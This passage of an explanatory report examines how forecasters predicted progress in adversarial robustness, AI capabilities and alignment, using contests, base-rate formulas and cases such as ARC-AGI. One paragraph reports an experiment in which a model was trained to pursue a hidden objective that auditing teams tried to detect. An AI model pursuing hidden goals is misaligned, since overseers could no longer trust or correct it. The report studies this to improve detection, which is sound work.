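| Little commercial demand | Mostly not | Companies need some other guarantees much more |
| Too little data | Partly | The 50,000 pictures are particular to CIFAR-10, but robustness can need more data than accuracy on other tasks too |
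| Networks too small | Partly | The law covers many kinds of data, but today's language models are far larger than these classifiers |
| Conflict with accuracy | Yes, for some tasks | It arises where the most informative clues are also easy to manipulate |
| Patterns people can't see | Yes | Any network trained only for good average results can learn them |

Of the benchmark's own problems, only the ceiling has been measured. The record network falls 26 points short of a perfect score. Invalid images account for about 7 of those points, or 9 to 10 if we count all the errors that people made. That leaves at least 16 points, more than 60% of the shortfall, for the other explanations. Nobody has separated their effects, and they overlap, since a network may need more data to stop relying on fragile patterns.

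Goodfellow's main reason for the slow progress, that the defender has to commit to a defense first, would also apply to alignment. It holds for any system that its developers release and can't quickly change. It matters less for a company that can watch for attacks on its own servers and update the model within days.

Some evidence suggests that the computation needed to make language models robust grows more slowly than their size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes an experiment with spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The experiment measured how much computation adversarial training needed before an automated search for harmful wordings succeeded less than 10% of the time. That amount rose roughly with the 0.6th power of model size, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. The computation used for the original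 training rose tenfold, so adversarial training took up a shrinking share of the total.

But the target was a 10% failure rate against one attack with a fixed amount of searching, on a task with two possible answers. When the researchers trained against a weaker attack instead, no model of any size reached the target.

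## What did forecasters predict, and how wrong were they?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest to predict the records on CIFAR-10 robustness and three other benchmarks. By June 2022 progress had been slower than forecast on robustness and faster than forecast on the other three. People have since cited the contest as evidence that forecasters underestimate progress on AI capabilities and overestimate progress on safety.

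### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants had until the end of September 2021 to predict the record on each benchmark as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check both their best guesses and whether the results fell within the range they considered likely. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over the four years, with larger payouts for the later dates. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average payout was about $80 per person for each benchmark.

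The other three benchmarks measure capabilities. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level, and Something Something v2 contains short videos to classify. The table gives each record as a percentage.

| Benchmark | Record in summer 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9 | 12.7 | 50.3 |
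| MMLU | 49.8 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Something Something v2 | – | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | about 66 | 70.4 | 66.6 |

Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting* that the MATH and MMLU results were above the forecasters' 90% ranges. The robustness result was 3.8 points below the forecast, but within the range they had considered possible.

The robustness miss looks larger relative to the change forecasters expected. They expected the record to rise by about four points in under a year, but it rose by less than one. On MATH, they expected a gain of 5.8 points, but the actual gain was 43.4, more than seven times as much. On MMLU, the gain was about two and a half times what they expected.

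The exact deadline also mattered. The MATH record was about 7% until Google published its language model Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If the contest had ended a day earlier, forecasters would have been too optimistic about MATH as well as robustness. The robustness record also moves in steps. It passed the forecast of 70.4% about eight months late, when Zekai Wang's model reached 70.69% in February 2023.

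Steinhardt scored the 2023 forecasts for MATH and MMLU but not for robustness. The MATH forecasts of 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025 were all far too low, and Minerva had almost reached the 2025 figure three years early. A separate forecasting question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

### Were these forecasters unusually bad?

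Steinhardt considered whether the prizes were too small, the participants too unskilled or the software too restrictive. Hypermind limited how wide a distribution could be, which made some forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a looser limit would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% range. He didn't think it would have done the same for his MATH forecast, which he called "quite poor".

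Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The group had better pay and software than Hypermind's forecasters, but these do not seem to have been enough to make its forecast accurate. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, so the group would have considered that score in 2022 very unlikely.

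Lifland had expected slower progress than the crowd on every benchmark in the contest. His general doubts about AI progress were badly wrong on MATH and MMLU and made his forecasts there worse, but they must have helped on robustness, where the crowd's forecast was too high and a record can't go down. He still finished slightly above average in the 2022 round, at 70th out of 146.

In his own review, Lifland attributed the misses partly to underestimating how many easy improvements remained after GPT-3 brought a surge of interest in language models. He had also given too little weight to how fast scores on new language benchmarks usually rise. On SuperGLUE, for example, models passed the human score in about a year and a half. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed to a closer precedent in a comment on Steinhardt's post. The best score on the LAMBADA benchmark had gone from 7.3% to 49% within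 a year of publication, almost exactly what later happened on MATH.

That precedent could have improved the MATH forecast but would have made the robustness forecast worse. MATH was a few months old in August 2021 and few people had worked on it, whereas researchers had been trying to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for years. A forecaster needed to know how much easy improvement was left on each benchmark.

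Forecasters who learned from the first round did better in the second. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU, possibly because some had not updated their earlier predictions.

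### The line that pointed to 90%

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini recalls his own informal forecast from 2020, when AutoAttack appeared. On a plot of the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, progress looked roughly linear, which made him "pretty optimistic", and accuracy seemed on track to reach about 90% within a few years.

Extrapolating from the leaderboard figures gives a similar line. If the record had kept rising at its early pace of about 6.5 points a year after October 2020, it would have reached 89% by April 2024. The actual record at that point was 73.71%.

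A straight line through percentages eventually passes 100%, so forecasters often extrapolate the odds instead. Carlini tried to scale his plot this way. The calculation goes as follows:

1. In June 2017 the best model, at 44.04%, got 0.79 attacked images right for every one it got wrong.
2. In October 2020 the best model, at 65.87%, got 1.93 right for every one wrong, so the odds had multiplied by about 2.45 in 40 months.
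3. At the same pace, they would have multiplied by about 2.57 in the next 42 months, to 4.95.
4. Odds of 4.95 to 1 correspond to an accuracy of 83%.

The actual odds in April 2024 were 2.80 to 1. The more careful method lowers the error from 15 points to between 9 and 10. It still assumes that the early pace would continue, although much of the early gain came from one-time steps, such as adding extra photographs for the first time.

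The Hypermind forecasters made this mistake to a lesser degree. They predicted 70.4% for June 2022, while the straight line gives about 77%. They had presumably noticed that the record was hardly moving in 2021. They expected less than half the gain that the old trend implied, but the actual gain was even smaller.

### Forecasting a solution

Predicting next year's score is easier than predicting when the whole problem will be solved. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, attempted the harder forecast in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It gave these probabilities relative to the arrival of transformative AI, a common term for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did:

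| Robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

"Solved" here means that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a much lower bar than perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10. The problem would still count as solved if an attacker could permanently trick an AI system into paying 10% too much in a trade. It could also be wrongly counted as solved, because it is hard to tell a system that nobody can exploit from one that nobody has yet tried to exploit.

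FAR.AI based the 20% on the chance of a sudden insight and on the possibility that robustness would improve gradually along with capabilities. It had reason to doubt the second, because its researchers had trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Their program won 97% of its games by exploiting a weakness, so KataGo's skill had not made it robust.

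The 45% estimate rests mostly on financial incentives. Once a large part of the world economy runs on AI that attackers can exploit, companies and governments will have strong reasons to pay for a solution. FAR.AI compares this with cryptography, where analysts could break every practical cipher for decades until designers produced ones that held up. But better AI also helps attackers. If attack and defence keep improving at the same pace, the problem may never be solved. Humans, for example, can still be manipulated even though they evolved among other people who try to manipulate them.

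Nobody can score this forecast yet, and the 20% depends on when the forecaster expects transformative AI to arrive. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that it arrives within ten years. If it does, the forecaster gives robustness a 5% chance of being solved first. If it arrives later, the chance is 35%. The average is 20%, but someone who shares these estimates and is sure that transformative AI will arrive within ten years should say 5%. FAR.AI also considers a solution within a decade unlikely, given the limited progress of the previous decade.

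The Metaculus question *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* concerns attackers whose images don't have to stay close to an original picture. At one point, its 77 forecasters gave a median date of 25 August 2026. They put a quarter of their probability before late July 2024 and a quarter after early July 2029.

The median date has passed, and even the much narrower CIFAR-10 problem remains unsolved. This is only weak evidence that forecasters were too optimistic, because a median forecast gives the event only a 50% chance of happening by that date. Some of the forecasts were also out of date. In autumn 2025, the crowd still put a quarter of its probability before August 2024, probably because many participants had never updated their predictions.

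### The wider record on AI progress

The idea that forecasters underestimate AI comes largely from forecasts about language models and mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the clearest case. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events of all kinds) or experts in the relevant subjects. On average, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

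Lifland made a similar mistake. After Minerva appeared, he moved his median date for an olympiad gold from 2047 to 2033, which was still eight years too late.

The experts in the tournament did better on MATH. Their median for 2024 was 80%, and they gave a 5% chance to anything above 95%. The record at the start of 2025 was 94.8%, near the top of their range. The superforecasters at first considered 55% almost out of reach because many hadn't heard about Minerva, and they raised their forecasts later in the tournament. The two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions, on AI and other subjects, that had resolved by mid-2025.

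*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found weak and inconclusive evidence of the opposite on older Metaculus questions, that the crowd had expected more progress than occurred. It collected 259 questions about AI, took the crowd's prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, and examined those that had resolved. Open Philanthropy (2023), a large funder of AI safety research, scored a set of 111 Metaculus questions on AI, 69 of which had resolved clearly by June 2023. It also cites a March 2023 analysis that found Metaculus less accurate on some AI questions than on its questions in general.

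In one of the older questions, forecasters slightly overestimated progress in a capability, ordinary image recognition. On Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021), 33 forecasters predicted that an index of image classifier performance would be 131 in February 2023. The actual value was 128.94.

Forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which Epoch AI wrote with two other organisations, describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%. The result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, was about 20 points too low. According to the analysis, the survey is meant to track the view that AI will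 soon automate AI research. It may therefore have attracted people who expect fast progress.

Prominent public predictions have tended to be too high. *2025 in AI predictions* reviewed predictions for that year and found that most had overestimated AI. People who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make predictions that others notice, so this is weak evidence of what the average expert believed.

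Forecasters badly underestimated language models between 2021 and 2022, and some then corrected much of the error. The record doesn't show that capabilities always arrive early. All of these forecasts covered short periods, while many alignment forecasts look ten years ahead or more. The institute hopes to find out whether accuracy over a few years predicts accuracy over longer periods, but it explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that it will need results from the questions that resolve by 2030.

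### Deadlines for alignment itself

AI companies have set at least two dated goals for alignment. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then have many copies of it work on the remaining problems.

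That December the team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and on language tasks the resulting model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. The company dissolved the team the same week, ten months after announcing it, and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

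The deadline is July 2027, seven months from now. If OpenAI misses it, forecasters won't learn much about how hard alignment is, because the company gave up the planned effort less than a quarter of the way through. That decision does show that a forecast based on a company's goal should include the chance that the company stops trying. Forecasts about CIFAR-10 didn't have to allow for this, because thousands of independent researchers kept working whatever any one laboratory did.

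The second goal comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network and how that produces its behaviour. In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His forecast was more cautious than this goal. He said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, the field would develop a kind of brain scan for AI models that would reveal a wide range of faults.

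The interpretability deadline is either less than a month away or at the end of next year, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. Either way, the prediction will be hard to score, because showing that a method detects most problems requires knowing how many there are, and nobody knows that for a real model.

Researchers can get around this by planting a fault. In an Anthropic experiment published in March 2025, one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find it. Three succeeded, including teams that used interpretability tools. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. A series of such tests could give the goal a measurable success rate, but only for the kinds of fault that researchers think to plant.

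Both companies stated goals, and OpenAI said from the start that it might not succeed. A company can set an ambitious deadline to attract staff or focus its work even if it thinks it will probably miss it. Amodei's essay gives both a goal and a prediction, several years apart, and a forecaster should use the prediction.

### How much evidence is there for a pattern?

Steinhardt found the 2022 results somewhat worrying because they suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety slowly. But the contest included only one benchmark related to safety, and he scored it on only one date.

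If each of the four results had independently been equally likely to land above or below its forecast, the chance of the three capability benchmarks landing above and the robustness benchmark below would have been one in 16. The true chance was probably higher, because MATH and MMLU both depend on language models and tend to rise together.

The contest results could also mean that forecasters underestimated language models in particular, and would have made a similar mistake about a safety benchmark that depended on them. The two very large surprises were both on language benchmarks. The video and robustness benchmarks both involve images, and both results were within four points of the forecast, one above and one below.

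A different robustness benchmark could have reversed the result. Measured and certified robust accuracy on ImageNet both jumped in 2022 and early 2023, so anyone who extended the earlier trend in either would have been too pessimistic about safety.

Carlini's line adds little independent support, because it concerns the same CIFAR-10 record as the contest. The Metaculus question on unrestricted attackers covers a related problem, and its forecasts are partly outdated. Neither company's deadline has passed, and one company no longer has the team assigned to its goal. This leaves one well-documented case in which experienced forecasters overestimated robustness, by 3.8 points.

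Forecasters may also be wrong to treat safety as a single trend. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether scores on safety benchmarks follow models' general capabilities. Scores on some robustness benchmarks did, while other benchmarks seemed to measure something separate. Benchmarks with a fixed set of difficult inputs appeared more likely to follow capabilities than those where an attacker searches for new inputs against each model. The CIFAR-10 test uses such an attacker, so a more capable model doesn't automatically score higher on it. A forecaster who underestimates capabilities will also underestimate progress on the safety benchmarks that follow capabilities.

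## Do stalled research fields give useful base rates?

Researchers have worked on adversarial robustness for about twelve years without solving it. Reasonable ways of turning that history into a base rate put the chance of a solution within the next five years anywhere from under 2% to 47%. Comparing robustness with other stalled problems doesn't narrow the range much, because slow progress can suddenly speed up. On one well-known benchmark, the best score rose from 20% to 33% in four years, then passed 90% within about two more.

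### Forecasting from past cases

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped a team write a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. When the team's curriculum expert was then asked how long similar teams had needed, he said that about 40% had given up and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

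The expert knew about the earlier teams when he wrote down his own short estimate, but he hadn't thought to use them. Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, recommends a procedure that forces the forecaster to do so:

1. Find a class of similar past projects.
2. Work out how their results were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Railways, for example, cost on average 44.7% more than planners forecast. A planner who forecasts £1 billion for a railway should therefore expect to spend about £1.45 billion, unless there is good reason to think this railway is different.

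Flyvbjerg says a reference class must be broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. These demands conflict, and every case belongs to many classes. Robustness on CIFAR-10 counts as an image benchmark, a computer security problem and an open research question, and problems in these three classes take very different lengths of time to solve. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects several accounts of probability, not only the one that defines it as a frequency. Flyvbjerg accepts that choosing a class is harder for new technologies, which have few precedents.

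A forecaster who looks only at robustness has a single case, which isn't a reference class. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, calls this reasoning by analogy, because the sample is small and the likeness can be loose. He complains that people give it the credit that reference-class forecasting earned with larger samples. One critic defends the looser practice, saying that looking for patterns across cases had often improved their own predictions. Both could be right, because an analogy can improve a forecast without supplying a base rate.

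### A starting estimate for unsolved problems

Planners can estimate what a railway will cost by averaging the costs of finished ones, but forecasters of research goals often have to estimate when something will happen for the first time. For example, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that researchers will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. It defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost.

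He began with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. AI research started in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, and 91% in the first ten years. Ambitious projects almost never succeed that fast. The estimate also depends on the unit of time, since counting months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

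Davidson's remedy was to replace the 50% with a more realistic chance of success in the first year of work. He looked for it in four reference classes:

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; conservative estimate 1 in 300, optimistic 1 in 50 |
| Other transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 |
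| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

He settled on roughly 1 in 300, which implies a 25% chance of success in the first century of work. This lowers the estimate for 2036 from 20% to 4%. Counting researchers' working years instead of calendar years raises it to 8%, and counting computing power raises it to 15%. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

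A forecaster's initial estimate also determines how much they should learn from failure. Suppose a traveller in an unfamiliar country sees no rain for ten days. If the traveller initially thought the chance of rain was 1 in 2 each day, Laplace's rule lowers it to 1 in 12. If the initial estimate was 1 in 50, it falls only to 1 in 60. Likewise, someone who expected robustness to take a century should change their forecast very little after twelve years without a solution.

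Davidson calls all his arguments for the starting chance fairly weak. His model also deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems already were, so it is not a complete forecast. A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the model in simpler terms, objected that research has no clear "first trial" whose chance anyone could estimate. That is a fair criticism of the model's realism, but a forecaster who uses Laplace's rule to avoid choosing a starting chance still assumes one of 50%.

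### Extending the trend

The most direct way to use the robustness record is to extrapolate it to a target. A natural target on CIFAR-10 is 90% robust accuracy, which is Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of human performance.

As before, it is better to extend the odds than the percentages. Their logarithm is known as the logit:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, steady progress means the odds multiply by the same factor in each period. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1.

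1. From June 2017 to October 2020, the odds rose from 0.79 to 1.93, multiplying by 2.45 in 40 months.
2. To get from 1.93 to 9, they had to multiply by another 4.66. At the same pace that takes 69 months, which gives a date in the middle of 2026.
3. From October 2020 to April 2024, they rose to 2.80, multiplying by only 1.45 in 42 months.
4. To get from 2.80 to 9, they have to multiply by 3.21. At the later pace that takes 131 months, which gives a date early in 2035.

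The first date has passed, and no model on the leaderboard is near 90%. The second is almost nine years later, although both come from the same series of scores. Even 2035 assumes that progress continued at the same pace after April 2024. If the record has really not improved since then and the old pace resumes now, the trend line reaches 90% at the end of 2037.

The choice of data series matters even more. For models trained only on the original 50,000 photographs, the best score rose from 57.14% to 58.09% between 2020 and 2024. At that pace, it would not reach 90% for more than 150 years.

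This method uses "solved" in the benchmark sense, and its target is fairly easy, since the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right. It could still be too optimistic, because if accuracy levels off near 90%, as Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts, the real curve will fall below the line before reaching the target.

### Counting years

Laplace's rule ignores the scores and uses only the fact that nobody has solved the problem yet. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, adapted it so that the answer no longer depends on whether the forecaster counts in months or years. The derivation goes as follows:

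1. Suppose the problem has a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, the chance per unit of time that somebody solves it. The chance that it stays unsolved for $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$.
2. Nobody knows $\lambda$, so treat every positive value as equally likely at the start.
3. After $T$ years without a solution, high values of $\lambda$ have become less plausible. Each value now has a weight proportional to $e^{-\lambda T}$, or $Te^{-\lambda T}$ once the weights add up to 1.
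4. The chance of another $t$ years without a solution is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over those weights:

$$\int_0^\infty T e^{-\lambda T}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

5. The chance of a solution within those $t$ years is therefore

$$\frac{t}{T+t}$$

If we count from 2014, robustness has been unsolved for 12 years, so the formula gives a 5/17, or 29%, chance of a solution in the next five years. If we count from 2017, when adversarial training took its lasting form, the chance is 5/14, or 36%. With the 2014 start, the formula also gives a 50% chance that the problem will stay unsolved for at least another 12 years, and a 10% chance that it will stay unsolved for at least another 108.

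Step 2 contains the prior, the assumption made before looking at any evidence. Sevilla and Erdil start from a different prior, which weights each rate in proportion to $1/\lambda$. That prior stays the same when the unit of time changes, but it puts so much weight on tiny rates that it gives no usable answer for an event that has never happened. So they add one imaginary success, which has the same effect as making all rates equally likely.

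The flat prior produces very optimistic forecasts for new problems. After one month of work, it gives an even chance of a solution in the next month. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is a poor guide when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

Davidson's remedy also works here. Suppose that, at the start, a well-informed person would have given the problem an even chance of being solved within $T_0$ years. In effect, this adds $T_0$ years of failure to the record:

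$$\frac{t}{T_0+T+t}$$

If that person expected in 2014 that a solution would take ten years, the chance of a solution in the next five years falls from 29% to 19%. It falls to 7% if they expected fifty years, and below 2% if they expected 300, which is roughly Davidson's figure for AGI. Nobody recorded such an expectation in 2014, so the forecaster has to guess it.

The formula works with any definition of "solved" that has gone unmet for the whole period. This is also a weakness, because it gives the same 29% chance for 90% robust accuracy and for 90% certified accuracy, which can't be equally likely. A model with 90% certified accuracy must also have at least 90% robust accuracy, but the reverse doesn't hold, and the certified record is more than 30 points lower.

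### Counting papers

Twelve years in a small field involve much less work than twelve years in a large one. A forecaster can allow for this by using papers instead of years in the formula. The list that Waseda University continues now has 16,503 papers and is growing by about 2,900 a year. Five more years at that rate would add about 14,600. The chance that one of them contains the solution is 14,600 divided by the resulting total of 31,100, or 47%.

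The 47% is much higher than the 29% because the field now publishes faster, so the next five years would almost double the total number of papers. But many of the recent papers concern other subjects, such as poisoned training data, backdoors and instructions hidden in chatbots' input. The 47% therefore makes sense only for a broad version of "solved in use", where machine learning systems of all kinds withstand attackers well enough for people to rely on them, a result that one paper is unlikely to achieve.

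For the narrower problem, leaderboard entries are a better count. *VanillaBench* lists 98 robust CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024, or 14 a year. Five more years at that rate would give a 42% chance of a solution. However, the leaderboard has no entries after 2024, and if the rate is zero, the formula gives a 0% chance.

The calculation also assumes that every paper has the same chance of success. Davidson preferred to assume that every 1% increase in total research has the same chance, because later work usually adds less than earlier work. Going from 100 papers to 101 then counts as much as going from 16,500 to 16,665. The field has gone through about 976 such increases since its first paper, and the next five years would add 64. The chance of a solution is then 64 out of 1,040, or 6%.

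| Method | What counts as solved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trend from 2017 to 2020 | 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Middle of 2026 |
| Trend from 2020 to 2024 | 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Early 2035 |
| Years, with a flat prior | Any sense | 29% within five years |
| Years, if people expected a ten-year wait | Any sense | 19% within five years |
| Papers, all counted equally | Reliable protection in use, for many kinds of system | 47% within five years |
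| Papers, counted by 1% increases | Reliable protection in use, for many kinds of system | 6% within five years |

For CIFAR-10, the later trend deserves the most weight because it uses the scores themselves and the most recent pace. If it continues, the record would be about 86% at the end of 2031, so reaching 90% by then would require only a modest acceleration. The 47% figure deserves the least weight because it depends on treating a paper about malware and a paper about image classifiers as equal attempts at the same problem.

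### ARC-AGI

Other fields can help show whether a slow trend is likely to speed up. The best-documented comparison is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet released in November 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles doesn't help much. Two people who tried the private test puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them.

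The best program in the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of simple programs. Four years later the record was only 33%, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024). Language models had grown enormously, but they barely helped at first, and GPT-3 solved none of the public test puzzles when asked directly. Chollet and colleagues took the slow improvement as evidence that progress towards general intelligence had stalled.

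Between June and November 2024, the record rose to 55.5%. Some teams had a language model write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. Others used test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on each puzzle's examples before it answers. The 2024 competition also offered $600,000 for reaching 85%, up from $20,000 in prizes in 2020, and attracted 1,430 teams.

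*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the best model solved more than 96% of the puzzles. Part of the jump came from looser limits on computation. Competition entries in 2024 could use about $10 of computation for the whole test, while the best model in 2026 used about $7 per puzzle.

Someone who extended the logit trend at the start of 2024 would have expected 85% in about 2038, at least twelve years too late. Laplace's rule, which uses only the number of years a problem has gone unsolved, would have worked better. The problem had then been unsolved for about four years, so the rule gave a one in three chance of a solution within the next two.

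Chollet and colleagues note that all the 2020 entries combined could solve 49% of the private puzzles, more than twice as many as the winner alone. This was a sign that faster progress was possible, since the record measured only the best single team's result and not what the existing methods could do together.

The organisers replaced the benchmark twice. The first replacement, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 and uses puzzles that require applying several rules in sequence. Its competition gave each entry four graphics processors and twelve hours to solve 240 puzzles (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The competition drew 1,455 teams (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and the best scored 24%. A Google model running without those limits had scored 84.6% by February 2026.

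ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. At launch, the best of the leading models scored 0.50% (Buntz 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions, and 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

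ARC Prize had predicted that AI would keep needing more moves than people, even in games it could win. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize doesn't consider this proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. But AI went from solving almost none of the benchmark to solving almost all of it, with no gradual rise that a forecaster could have extrapolated.

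### Progress that disappeared on re-testing

Two other fields looked stuck for a different reason. Re-tests showed that most of the rise in their published scores wasn't real.

Researchers in one field have proposed many training methods to make models work on data unlike their training data. For example, a network might learn to recognise animals from photographs and paintings, then have to recognise them in sketches. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, and used it to compare fourteen methods with the same networks and the same amount of tuning. None beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Later gains came largely from averaging a network's weights over the course of training and from starting with larger networks already trained on far more images.

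In the other field, metric learning, researchers train networks to place similar pictures close together, so that a search for one photograph of a bird finds others of the same species. Researchers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of ten-year-old methods. Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim re-ran the methods under equal conditions in 2020 and found that the real improvement was marginal at best.

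In 2019, a forecaster extrapolating from the published scores would have been projecting from progress that hadn't happened. Robustness research had the same problem before AutoAttack, but its record is now better than these two fields' records were, because its gains since 2017 have held up when re-tested.

| Problem | Flat period | What ended the stall | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 to early 2024 | Language models that write programs, test-time training, more computation | Above 96% by February 2026 |
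| ARC-AGI-2 | Less than a year | Stronger general models | 84.6% by February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | A few months in 2026 | A stronger general model | 62.7% or 99.9% by September 2026, depending on the conditions |
| Shifted data | Years before 2020, seen only on re-testing | Larger pretrained networks, averaged weights | Scores have risen, but no agreed score counts as solved |
| Metric learning | About a decade before 2020, seen only on re-testing | The re-test revealed the stall but didn't end it | No agreed score counts as solved |
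| CIFAR-10 robustness, original photographs only | Since 2020 | Nothing so far | 58.09% |
| CIFAR-10 robustness, with added images | Much of 2021 and 2022 | Better image generators | 73.71%, with no newer entries since 2024 |

Most of the stalls that ended did so with help from outside the field, usually from better general models. Ready-made image generators also raised certified accuracy on ImageNet in 2022. A lack of past progress is therefore weak evidence that a problem will stay unsolved if a general advance could be applied to it. But ARC-AGI has no attacker looking for the model's mistakes after training, so a stronger model can score higher on it without becoming harder to fool.

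These cases don't give us a base rate either. ARC-AGI is well known partly because its stall ended dramatically, and a list of famous stalls leaves out the problems that people quietly abandoned.

### Choosing a case because it stalled

The robustness record has the opposite bias when people use it to forecast alignment, since they cite it largely because it went badly. Suppose researchers took up 100 problems twelve years ago and solved 90 of them. Anyone who picks an example from the other ten is certain to pick a problem that has gone unsolved for twelve years, but the base rate for a new problem staying unsolved that long is 10%.

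The bias doesn't affect forecasts about robustness. A forecaster predicting when one of the ten remaining problems will be solved should compare it with the other nine, since the easy ones have already been solved. The bias matters only when the forecaster uses the record on robustness to predict progress on a different problem, such as how to oversee a model whose work people can't check.

Sevilla and Erdil illustrate the principle with pandemics. If a record of pandemics starts in the year of the first known one, that pandemic shouldn't count as evidence of how common pandemics are, because the record was bound to include it.

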